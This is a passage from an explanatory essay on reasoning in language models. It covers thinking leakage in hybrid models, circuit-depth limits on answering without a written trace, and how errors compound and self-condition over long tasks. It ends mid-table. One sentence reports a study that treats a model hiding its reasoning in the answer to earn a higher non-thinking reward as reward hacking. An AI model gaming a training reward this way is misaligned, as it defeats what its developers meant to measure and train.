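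The paper's AIME 2024 results, all for models of roughly the same size, show how much the phrase "without thinking" can cover:

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Average tokens | Hesitation words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 23.3% | 12,506 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary hybrid built from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, thinking off | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
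| Path-Lock Expert built from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, thinking off | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.3% | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 68.0% | 16,466 | 98.35 |

The controlled comparison is between the third and fourth rows, because those two models had the same starting weights and training examples. Separate blocks halved the length of the answers, removed most of the hesitation words and raised accuracy by 9 points. Thinking-off accuracy can therefore rise while leakage falls, so leakage isn't the only thing that contributes to it.

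Qwen3-4B-Instruct is hard to classify. Alibaba released it as a non-thinking model, which makes it a standard model by label, but it writes nearly 10,000 tokens per problem and scores within 5 points of the hybrid model with thinking on. Its developers seem to have moved the step-by-step working from the reasoning trace into the answer.

The second row's average of 12,506 tokens doesn't look like deliberation, because the responses contain almost no hesitation words. The group's earlier paper measured only 5,022 tokens for the same model on the same problems. Small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the token limit, and a few such responses could inflate the average, so length alone is weak evidence of leakage.

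### What happens when developers train with thinking off

Answers without a reasoning trace take little compute, so many researchers have tried to improve them by training hybrid models with thinking off. The reported gains are often large, but two studies from the autumn of 2026 both found that much of the improvement comes from the model returning to its thinking-mode behavior even with thinking off.

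Zhu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with thinking off throughout. They rewarded correct answers and scored each attempt against others at the same question, as DeepSeek did for R1. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, compared with 0.74 for the original model with thinking on. During training, the 8B model's responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its hesitation words increased from 1.3 to 13 per response. With thinking on, the original model wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and well over a hundred such words per response. Training therefore closed a little under half of the accuracy gap, with responses a little under half as long as the original model's with thinking on.

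That could be a coincidence, since a model that learns to solve harder problems might need longer answers anyway. So the researchers intervened in the trained model in several ways, and two of the results are hard to explain without leakage.

In one experiment, they amplified the weight change from training. They ran the model with weights W + c·ΔW, where W is the original set of weights, ΔW is the change that training made, and c is above 1. At c = 3, about half of the responses contained the closing tag that ends a trace, even though the model had never opened one. The original model had not produced this tag once in 1,260 responses with thinking off, nothing in the prompt called for it, and the reward did not depend on it. The tag typically appeared 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in a normal thinking-on response. The amplified model's accuracy reached 0.72 at best,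 just under the original model's 0.74 with thinking on.

The other intervention changed the trained model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Zhu and colleagues first found eight directions in these lists that best separate thinking on from thinking off in the original model. While the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its values along those directions with the original model's values for the same text. Without the replacement, the original model got 34 of 180 responses right and the trained model got 74. With it, the trained model got 44, losing three quarters of its gain. Replacing values along the eight directions in which activations vary most lowered the number of correct responses by 9, and using eight random directions did not lower it.

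The model shifted toward thinking even though nobody rewarded it for thinking. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training questions and found that, among answers to the same question, the correct ones looked slightly more like thinking than the wrong ones, by only a few percentage points on their measure. Because training favors the correct answers at every step, this small difference adds up.

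Developers had already seen a cruder form of this. When a training scheme gives a higher reward for correct answers without a trace, a model can close the trace immediately, so the response counts as non-thinking, and then do its thinking in the answer. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) reports that *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) treats this as reward hacking and limits it by capping the length of non-thinking answers, with a separate cap for each question.

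### Steering and counter-steering

Liu and Honavar's own study covers more training methods and measures the leakage. They trained each of three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B) with thinking off in three ways: by rewarding correct answers, by having the model imitate written reasoning, and by having it learn from a frozen copy of itself. They tested the models on 120 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each.

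For each untrained model, they first averaged the activations at layer 20 over many responses with thinking on, then subtracted the same average with thinking off. The result, v, is a list of numbers that gives the direction from the model's off state to its on state.

Liu and Honavar used steering to test whether moving along v is enough to improve the answers. Without changing any weights, they added a multiple of v to the layer-20 activations of three untrained models, with thinking off, at every token the models wrote. Accuracy rose with the multiple, and the best multiple produced between 92% and 110% of the gain from the best training run, exceeding that gain on one model. Steering also made the models write many more hesitation words than training did for the same accuracy, so it doesn't fully reproduce the effect of training.

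Counter-steering tests whether the trained models rely on that movement. The researchers measured how far training had shifted a model along v, then subtracted exactly that shift while the model wrote. If training had taught the model to solve problems in some new way unrelated to v, its accuracy should have held up. In the nine trained models that had improved and had moved toward thinking, an average of 54.5% of the gain vanished. The leakage ratio is the share that vanishes:

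leakage ratio = (accuracy after training − accuracy after counter-steering) / (accuracy after training − accuracy before training)

Suppose training raises a model's score from 20% to 45%, and counter-steering lowers it to 30%. Counter-steering has then removed 15 of the 25 points gained, or 60%. In the nine real cases, the share of the gain removed ranged from 42% to 79%. It was near 50% for training with rewards for correct answers and near 60% for imitation.

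Liu and Honavar give good evidence that the drop in accuracy depends on which direction is subtracted, and isn't just the result of disturbing the network's activations. Subtracting a random direction of matched size left accuracy almost unchanged. So did subtracting a direction built from the solution that the model writes after its trace, which suggests that the deliberation matters rather than the polished write-up. Two of the training runs had gone wrong, leaving the models less accurate and further from thinking than before. Undoing the shift in those two models meant adding v, and their accuracy rose. Counter-steering did cause more repetitive, broken responses, but 91% of the accuracy loss remained when the researchers counted only responses that ended normally.

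The ratio has a narrower meaning than "the share of the gain that is fake". The extra correct answers are real, and a user gets them. Training under a tight token limit may also teach a model to reason more briefly, which is worth having even if the reasoning is old. The remaining 21% to 58% isn't necessarily new skill either, because one direction at one layer may miss some of the leakage. Zhu and colleagues removed 22% of the gain when they exchanged a single direction and 75% with eight, so the number of directions clearly matters, although the two studies intervened differently. (Whether this kind of training ever adds ability is a wider dispute.)

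Both studies used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and tested them only on competition mathematics, the field where traces make the most difference. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Claude or GPT models, because that requires access to the models' activations. Larger models might separate the two modes more, and leakage might matter much less for factual questions, where thinking adds little.

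### Can a thinking-off score stand in for a standard model?

A thinking-off score measures how well a model that learned to write long traces performs when the software marks the trace as already finished. It is the best available control for judging what the separate trace adds to that model. The gap between the thinking-on and thinking-off scores probably underestimates what written reasoning contributes, because the model still writes some reasoning with thinking off. A tight token limit on the thinking-off setting has the opposite effect and widens the gap, as may have happened with DeepSeek-V4.

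A model with thinking off is a poor substitute for a standard model, because its score can be too high or too low. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B with thinking off scored 23%, far above the 7% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but 40 points below Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the standard model of its own family. No single correction factor would fix both errors. The class of standard models has changed, from models that gave short solutions to models that may write thousands of tokens of working in the answer.

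Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the length of the thinking-off answers and a count of their hesitation words beside the scores, and by allowing enough tokens in both settings for the model to finish. Turning thinking off isn't enough to test what a model can do with no written steps. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that reasoning models often keep reasoning when the prompt tells them to skip to the final answer, so a hard limit on answer length is safer. For the coin problem with fifty names, the evaluator would turn thinking off, ask for "heads" or "tails", and allow only a token or two, so that the model has to keep track of the coin inside its layers.

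## Why can a written trace solve problems that an immediate answer cannot?

A model that has to answer "heads" or "tails" in a single token gets one pass through its layers, but if it first writes fifty lines of working, it gets hundreds. According to the depth argument, some tasks need those extra passes however well the model is trained, because each step depends on the one before and a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.

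### Layers limit how many steps fit in a row

Within a pass, each layer processes every token at the same time, using what the layer below produced at that token and at earlier ones. A calculation that depends on the result of another therefore has to happen in a later layer, so a model with 40 layers has 40 successive rounds of computation. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process, but the number of rounds stays the same.

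Writing a token makes it deeper, because in the next pass the bottom layer can use something that took the whole previous pass to work out. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe each written token as "a kind of recurrent state", after an older type of network that carries a memory forward from word to word. (A transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models, and it has no such memory within a pass.)

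How much a written trace helps depends on how fast its length grows with the length of the question. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a trace adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If some widely held conjectures are true, a model with such a trace still can't determine whether one point can be reached from another on a map of one-way streets. A trace that grows in proportion to the question adds much more on tasks whose steps depend on each other.

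### Five cups

Five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row. Someone makes a series of swaps, each exchanging the cups at two positions. The task is to work out the final order from a list of the swaps.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
| 4 and 5 | A D E B C |

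To write each row of the right-hand column, a model only has to find the last order and the next swap, then exchange two letters, which takes no more work on the sixtieth row than on the first.

Now suppose the model has to write A D E B C immediately. It could carry out one swap per layer, which works until there are more swaps than layers. It can handle longer lists by merging swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together amount to one rearrangement, in which position 1 takes the cup from position 2, position 2 takes the cup from 5, and position 5 takes the cup from 1. The same layer can merge the third swap with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth at the same time. Two more rounds combine the three results. A thousand swaps take ten rounds this way and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list will exceed any fixed number of layers,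 but it may have to be very long.

A person adding a thousand numbers on paper needs many steps, but a model can in principle add them all at once because their order doesn't affect the sum. An attention head can average over all the earlier tokens in one operation, and multiplying the average of a thousand numbers by a thousand gives their sum.

No such shortcut works for the cups, because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 2 and 5 before positions 1 and 2 gives E A C D B, while the table's order of swaps gives B E C D A. A solver who only counts the swaps and finds an even number can rule out half of the 120 possible orders, but a guess among the remaining 60 is right one time in 60.

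The coin problem is worded like the cups problem, but it is the same kind of task as the sums. Only the number of flips matters, and the coin ends heads up if that number is even. The problem is a multi-step task when solved by the usual method, but it isn't a serial task, because a solver can count all the flips at once.

### Shallow circuits

Researchers make "a fixed number of rounds" precise by comparing a pass to a circuit of simple gates that take yes-or-no inputs. An AND gate outputs yes if all its inputs are yes, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power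 of the input's length. Majority gates make counting possible, so these circuits can add long lists of numbers, multiply, divide and sort.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why circuits suit these models better than older theories of computation do. Those theories classify machines by how they process symbols one after another, whereas a transformer processes them in parallel through a fixed series of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier proved that TC0 circuits can reproduce a single pass through a transformer, provided that the numbers inside the model gain digits only slowly as the text gets longer.

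Merging the cups in pairs needs a larger class, NC1, whose circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC1, so if constant-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in the class. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this is true. With four, the possible rearrangements break down into simpler parts that a circuit can handle by counting, so constant depth is enough.

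In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems, three of them serial. The models could solve the three serial problems only when they wrote out intermediate steps.

### The ceiling of a task

Those results say what some transformer could do with a long enough trace. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, published in September, start from a finished model and ask how well it can do without the content of its trace. Their limit is the task's ceiling, the best accuracy that any shallow circuit (their name for the constant-depth kind) can reach:

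ceiling(d, s) = highest accuracy of any circuit with depth at most d and at most n^s gates

Here n is the length of the input, and d and s are constants. The definition has to fix d and s in advance because a big enough circuit could store the answer to every possible question of a single given length.

He and colleagues call a task average-case serial if its ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed margin on long inputs, and maximally serial if the ceiling is no better than guessing. Li and colleagues' earlier notion, inherently serial, is weaker because it requires only that every shallow circuit fail on some inputs. Those inputs could be so rare that a model without a trace would still score close to 100%.

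The standard example of a maximally serial problem is similar to the cup problem. It uses A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The model is given n of these rearrangements, chosen at random, and must find their combined effect. A random guess is right one time in 60, or 1.7%.

A shallow circuit can't do even slightly better than that because, as the proof shows, a slight advantage on random lists could be turned into a correct answer on every list. Any list can be randomized by inserting a random shuffle followed by its reversal between each item and the next. Each pair cancels, so the combined effect of the list stays the same. But when each item is merged with the reversal before it and the shuffle after it, the list looks completely random. (Extra shuffles at the two ends change the result in a known way, which the circuit can undo.) A shallow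 circuit could make many such randomized copies in parallel and solve each with its slight advantage, and the pattern of the results would reveal the right answer. So if no shallow circuit can solve every list, none can have even a slight advantage on random ones.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about any transformer, whatever its training.

The necessity theorem shows that a model can't exceed the accuracy ceiling if its trace is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content. Producing the replacement takes a constant number of stages and reading it takes one pass, so the whole procedure is a shallow circuit.

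According to the depth theorem, no shallow process can produce, even approximately, the traces of a model whose accuracy exceeds the ceiling. The distance between two sources of traces is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of traces, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The distance between a shallow process and the model is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model with a perfect score on A5, that is at least 59/60, or about 0.98. Therefore, no training method can shorten the trace for such a task to a small, fixed number of tokens without losing accuracy. Developers can still cut the parts of a trace that don't build on earlier parts.

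The third theorem, locality, concerns the end of the trace, when only one pass remains before the answer. A shallow circuit must therefore be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished trace, so all the serial work has to be in the trace.

These theorems also explain what filler tokens can do. A filler token is text with no content, such as a dot, that takes the place of written steps. He and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which filler reproduced some of the gains from a trace, which made it look as if the content hardly mattered. But the software knows every dot in advance, so the model can process a hundred of them in one pass. They give each layer more places to do side calculations, and this can help with a sum. They add no rounds, so they can't replace the orders in the cup table once the list is long. (The same limit applies to latent reasoning models that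 run a fixed number of wordless passes, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that two such designs rarely needed those passes on logic problems.)

### Small transformers with a known ceiling

He et al. trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 items from A5. Models that learned to write the running result after each item got a perfect score at every length. When the researchers replaced this trace with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5% to 1.9%, the same as guessing. Models also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71% to 80% on 32-item lists with their trace and under 2% without it.

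This agreement with the theory is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers ran the same test on a task that works like a clock with 60 positions, where each item moves the hand forward by some amount. A shallow circuit can add up the moves, so the theoretical ceiling on accuracy without a trace is 100%. Erasing the trace still cut accuracy to the level of guessing, because the models had learned to depend on it even when the task didn't require it.

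At 128 items, the models that learned to answer without a trace solved the clock task completely and did no better than guessing on A5, as the theory predicts. On a task of intermediate difficulty, which combines a smaller clock with rearrangements of four objects, they got only a quarter of the answers right, although the ceiling for that task is also 100%. They had learned the part that counting can solve and were guessing among the four remaining possibilities. Training may therefore leave a model far below the ceiling.

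In one pass on A5, the same models could follow a list for about 8 items with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Each doubling of the depth roughly quadrupled the number of items, and every model handled far more than one item per layer.

The theory doesn't explain why models trained to write only every k-th running result all did no better than guessing. A trace with every second result still grows in proportion to the list, and a model that can follow 30 items in one pass can easily combine two. Training probably failed to find a solution that the models could have carried out.

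### Erasing and shuffling the traces of open models

The researchers also put the A5 problem into words for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full trace, the largest model got 62% right on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. With filler or no trace, no model got more than 3% at any length. The models hadn't learned to solve these problems in one pass. A lack of depth can't be the main reason, because they did equally badly on the clock task and a list of four is very short.

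Nobody knows the limit on how much ordinary mathematics a model can solve with an immediate answer. He et al. tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They let each model finish its trace, edited the trace, and then forced the model to answer immediately. Erasing the trace lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025.

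These losses are much larger than those Ma and colleagues found when they skipped a similar model's trace, probably because their model could still write out a solution in its answer, while the model here had no room for any working.

Between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 answers were still correct without the trace, and the largest model did best. The ceiling for solving these problems in one pass is therefore at least 33%. The other two thirds are not necessarily serial, because a model with different training might solve more of them in one pass.

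When the researchers kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's traces on AIME 2024, accuracy followed the share of problems for which that part already contained the answer:

| Part of the trace kept | Answer already in it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

So the model was usually still working out the answer a quarter of the way through the trace. If it had already settled on the correct answer, forcing it to answer then would have produced that answer much more often.

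Shuffling the sentences of a finished trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model or benchmark. This result fits the locality theorem. The order may still have mattered while the model was writing the trace. By the time the researchers shuffled it, one of its sentences already stated the answer, and the last pass only had to find it.

Shuffling the trace's individual tokens did as much harm as erasing the trace. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the AIME problems and 33% on MATH-500, even though between 33% and 45% of the shuffled traces still contained the answer intact. He and colleagues argue that a single pass can't put the tokens back in order because that is serial work. A simpler explanation may be enough, which is that the model has never had to read text like this and has no way to tell which of the many numbers is the answer.

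### How far the argument reaches

The theorems describe what happens as inputs keep growing. They set no limit for a list of 50 swaps or for any particular AIME problem, because a large enough shallow circuit can handle every input up to a given length. They also don't give the length at which a real model reaches its limit. If a large model learned to merge swaps in pairs, it could combine a thousand of them in ten rounds. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

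The results for A5 and the five cups also assume that constant-depth circuits can't solve every problem in NC1. This is a standard conjecture, but it was still unproved in September 2026, when He and colleagues listed it as open. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving strong limits on such circuits as "a central open problem". None of the computer-science titles in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of proofs OpenAI's models had produced by early October, is about this question.

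Standard conjectures have become less safe to rely on. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any method for certain logic puzzles must be. He also discusses the two companies' November proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that two classes of algebraic problems differ. So AI might soon settle the NC1 question too, in either direction. If the conjecture is false, the ceiling for five cups is 100%. That wouldn't make any existing model better at the task, just as the existence of a shallow circuit for the intermediate task didn't help the small transformers that failed to learn it.

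One version of the theory needs no such assumption. It supposes that the numbers inside the model have a fixed number of digits, however long the text gets. A pass then can't count without limit, and it corresponds to a circuit without majority gates. For such circuits even the coin problem is maximally serial, and the highest possible accuracy on long lists is barely above 50%. Mathematicians proved this decades ago, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that constant-depth circuits of this kind need exponentially many gates to solve the problem on every input. Real models use numbers of fixed size, often 16 bits, but 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 values, which is plenty for counting the flips of fifty people. The coin problem is therefore serial only at lengths that few tests reach.

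There is some evidence that the distinction holds outside specially designed tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of models with 16-bit numbers, found that writing out steps improved results on benchmarks of serial problems but not on tasks that shallow circuits can solve.

### What the accuracy curves should look like

For a model that answers immediately, the theory predicts that how accuracy changes with length depends on the task. On a serial task, accuracy can start near 100%, but beyond some length it must fall to the ceiling, which is 1.7% for A5. More layers or better training can move the drop to longer lists but can't remove it. On a sum or a coin problem, accuracy could in principle stay flat, although many models will fall short because they never learned the parallel method.

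A model that writes a trace has no such drop as long as the trace can grow with the task, but a token budget limits that growth. If a model needs 20 tokens to write each new order of the cups, a budget of 16,384 tokens covers about 800 swaps. Beyond that, it would have to combine several swaps in each step, and on long enough lists it would drop to the same ceiling as a standard model.

The theory shows only that a model with a long enough trace could get everything right. The small transformers did get everything right on lists of 128 items, but the Qwen3 models never scored above 7.5% on lists of more than eight rotations, even with their full traces. Most of that failure probably came from mistakes in individual steps, since the models were free to write down every intermediate orientation and so weren't limited by their depth.

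## How do errors build up over many steps in each class?

A model that writes down every intermediate result can still get one wrong, and a long task gives it many chances to do so. The simplest way to estimate the effect is to assume that the model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened earlier. The probability of completing t steps without an error is then p^t. If the model is 99% accurate at each step, it completes 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

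### The compounding formula

The horizon length at a success rate s is the number of steps, H, at which p^H has fallen to s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is about 693.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
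| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times longer. A rise in step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single questions, so Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests make progress look slower than it is. They point to data from the evaluation group METR on the 50% horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For the best models on software tasks, it doubled about every seven months. A model can double its horizon by halving its error rate, and each halving adds fewer percentage points of accuracy than the one before.

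The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, that each step is independent of the others, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only to illustrate the effect, and none of them holds in practice.

### Where real runs depart from the formula

Much of the evidence comes from agents, which are models that use tools and read the results in a loop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for agents, reports that real accuracy is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the formula predicts.

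In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. These averages probably include steps taken after an earlier mistake, so some of the fall may come from agents building on wrong results.

Success rates on whole tasks seem to show the opposite. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human, which is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. In 2026 he concluded that the chance of failing probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why such data can't settle the question, a problem Ord had raised in a footnote. If an agent has an error rate of 1% per step on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, the average starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on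 easy tasks are still free of errors, but only 12% of the runs on hard ones are. Most of the error-free runs are then on easy tasks, so the average error rate among them is down to 2.2%, even though the rate on each task has stayed the same.

A better method is to run the same steps with and without the agent's own history. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) describes one such comparison, ChainSWE, which uses 100 chains of software faults. Agents fixed 58.9% of the faults when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. The faults were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the agents' earlier changes, which means the steps aren't independent.

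Models also correct some of their mistakes. On several benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as standard models did. On LogiQA2, a test of logic questions, the standard models recovered more often. Agents can also miss mistakes that are in plain view. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. (A sample made up only of failures can't show how often agents do recover.)

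Correction can also come from outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that made more than a million moves without an error in a puzzle with 20 disks, by having model calls vote on each move. By the formula, a single model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million for an even chance of doing this. Voting makes it much easier. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, the votes are independent, and the first answer to get three votes wins. Even if all the wrong votes go to the same answer, a wrong answer wins only about once in 100,000 steps, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 70,000.

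### A running sum with nothing to plan

A model can fail a long task because it never finds the right plan or because it makes a mistake carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues suspected that execution mistakes explained many failures that other researchers had attributed to poor reasoning, including those in Apple's 2025 puzzle study. So they designed a task that doesn't require the model to plan or to recall anything from training.

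The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user sends one or more words, and the model must look up their values, add them to a running total and reply with the new total. In the paper's sample conversation, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the correct reply is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring the total to −39.

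The researchers scored the replies in two ways. Turn accuracy counts a reply as right if the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Task accuracy requires every total so far to be right.

The first experiment gave Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters one word per turn and allowed no written steps. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 95.5% would reach 50% after about 15 turns, but these models began closer to 100% and became less accurate as they went on. A lack of layers can't explain this decline, because each turn requires only one lookup and one addition, and the previous total is already in the text.

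The larger models lasted for more turns, even though some of the smaller ones were already near-perfect on a single step. To find the source of the errors, the researchers also tested the parts of the task separately. Models made almost no mistakes when they only looked up values or only added two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster in the full task, so the difficulty seems to be keeping a running total while also looking up values.

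### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measuring accuracy on turn 100. If the history has no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from its length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong totals rises, the mistakes also reduce accuracy.

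Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1. Standard models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 with an error-free history, but they too became less accurate as the researchers added errors. This is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Larger models handled long tasks better but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

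A likely reason is that models learn to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a conversation full of wrong totals may be another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples.

Qwen3 models with thinking on did not self-condition. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Gemma3 models given chain-of-thought prompts still got worse as the history contained more errors.

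Models also simply copy earlier mistakes, which is different from self-conditioning because there the right total changes from turn to turn. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), accuracy dropped by 10–42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24–62% after five. When seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions, more than three quarters of their wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context.

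The evidence for self-conditioning is less rigorous outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, looked like self-conditioning, compared with 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. They caution that whether a step in such a run was correct is often a matter of opinion.

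### How long a sum can a model do in one response?

In another experiment, the model received all the words at once and had to give the final sum in one response. The researchers searched for the longest list on which it was right at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows the compounding formula applied to their results.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
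|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B, answering directly | No more than 6 | 1 in 27 or worse |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The 80% criterion is stricter than the usual 50%. If the formula held exactly, the 50% horizons would be about three times as long, or roughly 6,800 steps for GPT-5. The implied error rates are rough, because a model that adds several numbers at a time takes fewer steps than there are words.

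DeepSeek's V3 and R1 offer the best comparison between the classes because R1 is the thinking version of V3. V3 couldn't complete even four steps when answering directly, while R1 completed more than 100. But standard models also handled much longer lists when prompted to write out their steps, so a good part of the gap comes from writing out steps at all.

The standard models failed beyond six words apparently because they had not learned to add a long list in one pass. Their failure doesn't show that they had run out of layers, because a sum is not a serial task. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2×2 matrix products, in which the order matters. Without written steps, no model could multiply even two matrices, which takes eight multiplications and four additions. This isn't evidence of a depth limit either, because the models failed at a single step rather than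 over a long chain. With written steps, they all did much better.

These results are for models from 2025. *ExeWorldBench*, published in October 2026, tested newer reasoning models on a different task, writing code for 3D scenes that play out in several stages. Accuracy still fell as sequences got longer. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. One stage of a 3D scene involves far more work than a lookup and an addition, so 13 stages can't be compared with GPT-5's 2,176 words.

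### Why did thinking remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why Qwen3 did not self-condition. One is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer and may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the text. The other is that the software deleted each reasoning trace from the conversation after its turn, so the model may have worked on each turn afresh. The researchers read the traces and found no references to earlier answers.

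The comparison with chain-of-thought prompting can't distinguish between these explanations, because the thinking models differed from the prompted models in both their training and the text they were given. The researchers left the prompted models' earlier working in the conversation because the models stopped writing steps without it.

Deleting old traces can't be the whole explanation, because it left the wrong totals in place. With thinking on or off, Qwen3's history was a series of bare totals, some or all of them wrong. Thinking added a new trace before each reply. The model may have used that trace to add up all the words again from the beginning, in which case the old totals wouldn't matter. But the paper's definition of turn accuracy would count a total worked out from scratch as a wrong update whenever the previous total was wrong. So either the scoring was looser in this test,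 or the models did use the latest total.

Standard models did better when they saw less of the history. The researchers showed Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the longer it could continue the task. This works for a running sum, which requires only the last total, but many tasks depend on information from much earlier. A shorter history contains both less text and fewer errors, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

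Asking models to check the previous total before each update worked less well. It helped Gemma3 for a while, but the extra text soon filled its context window. Qwen3 with thinking on hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. A long context may itself reduce checking. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that reasoning models started fewer self-checks when the prompt contained additional material, so deleting old traces could help for this reason too.

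Reinforcement learning certainly doesn't make models immune to mistakes in their context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to check these drafts before writing their own. On ten hard AIME 2024 problems, with 16 attempts at each, the results were:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
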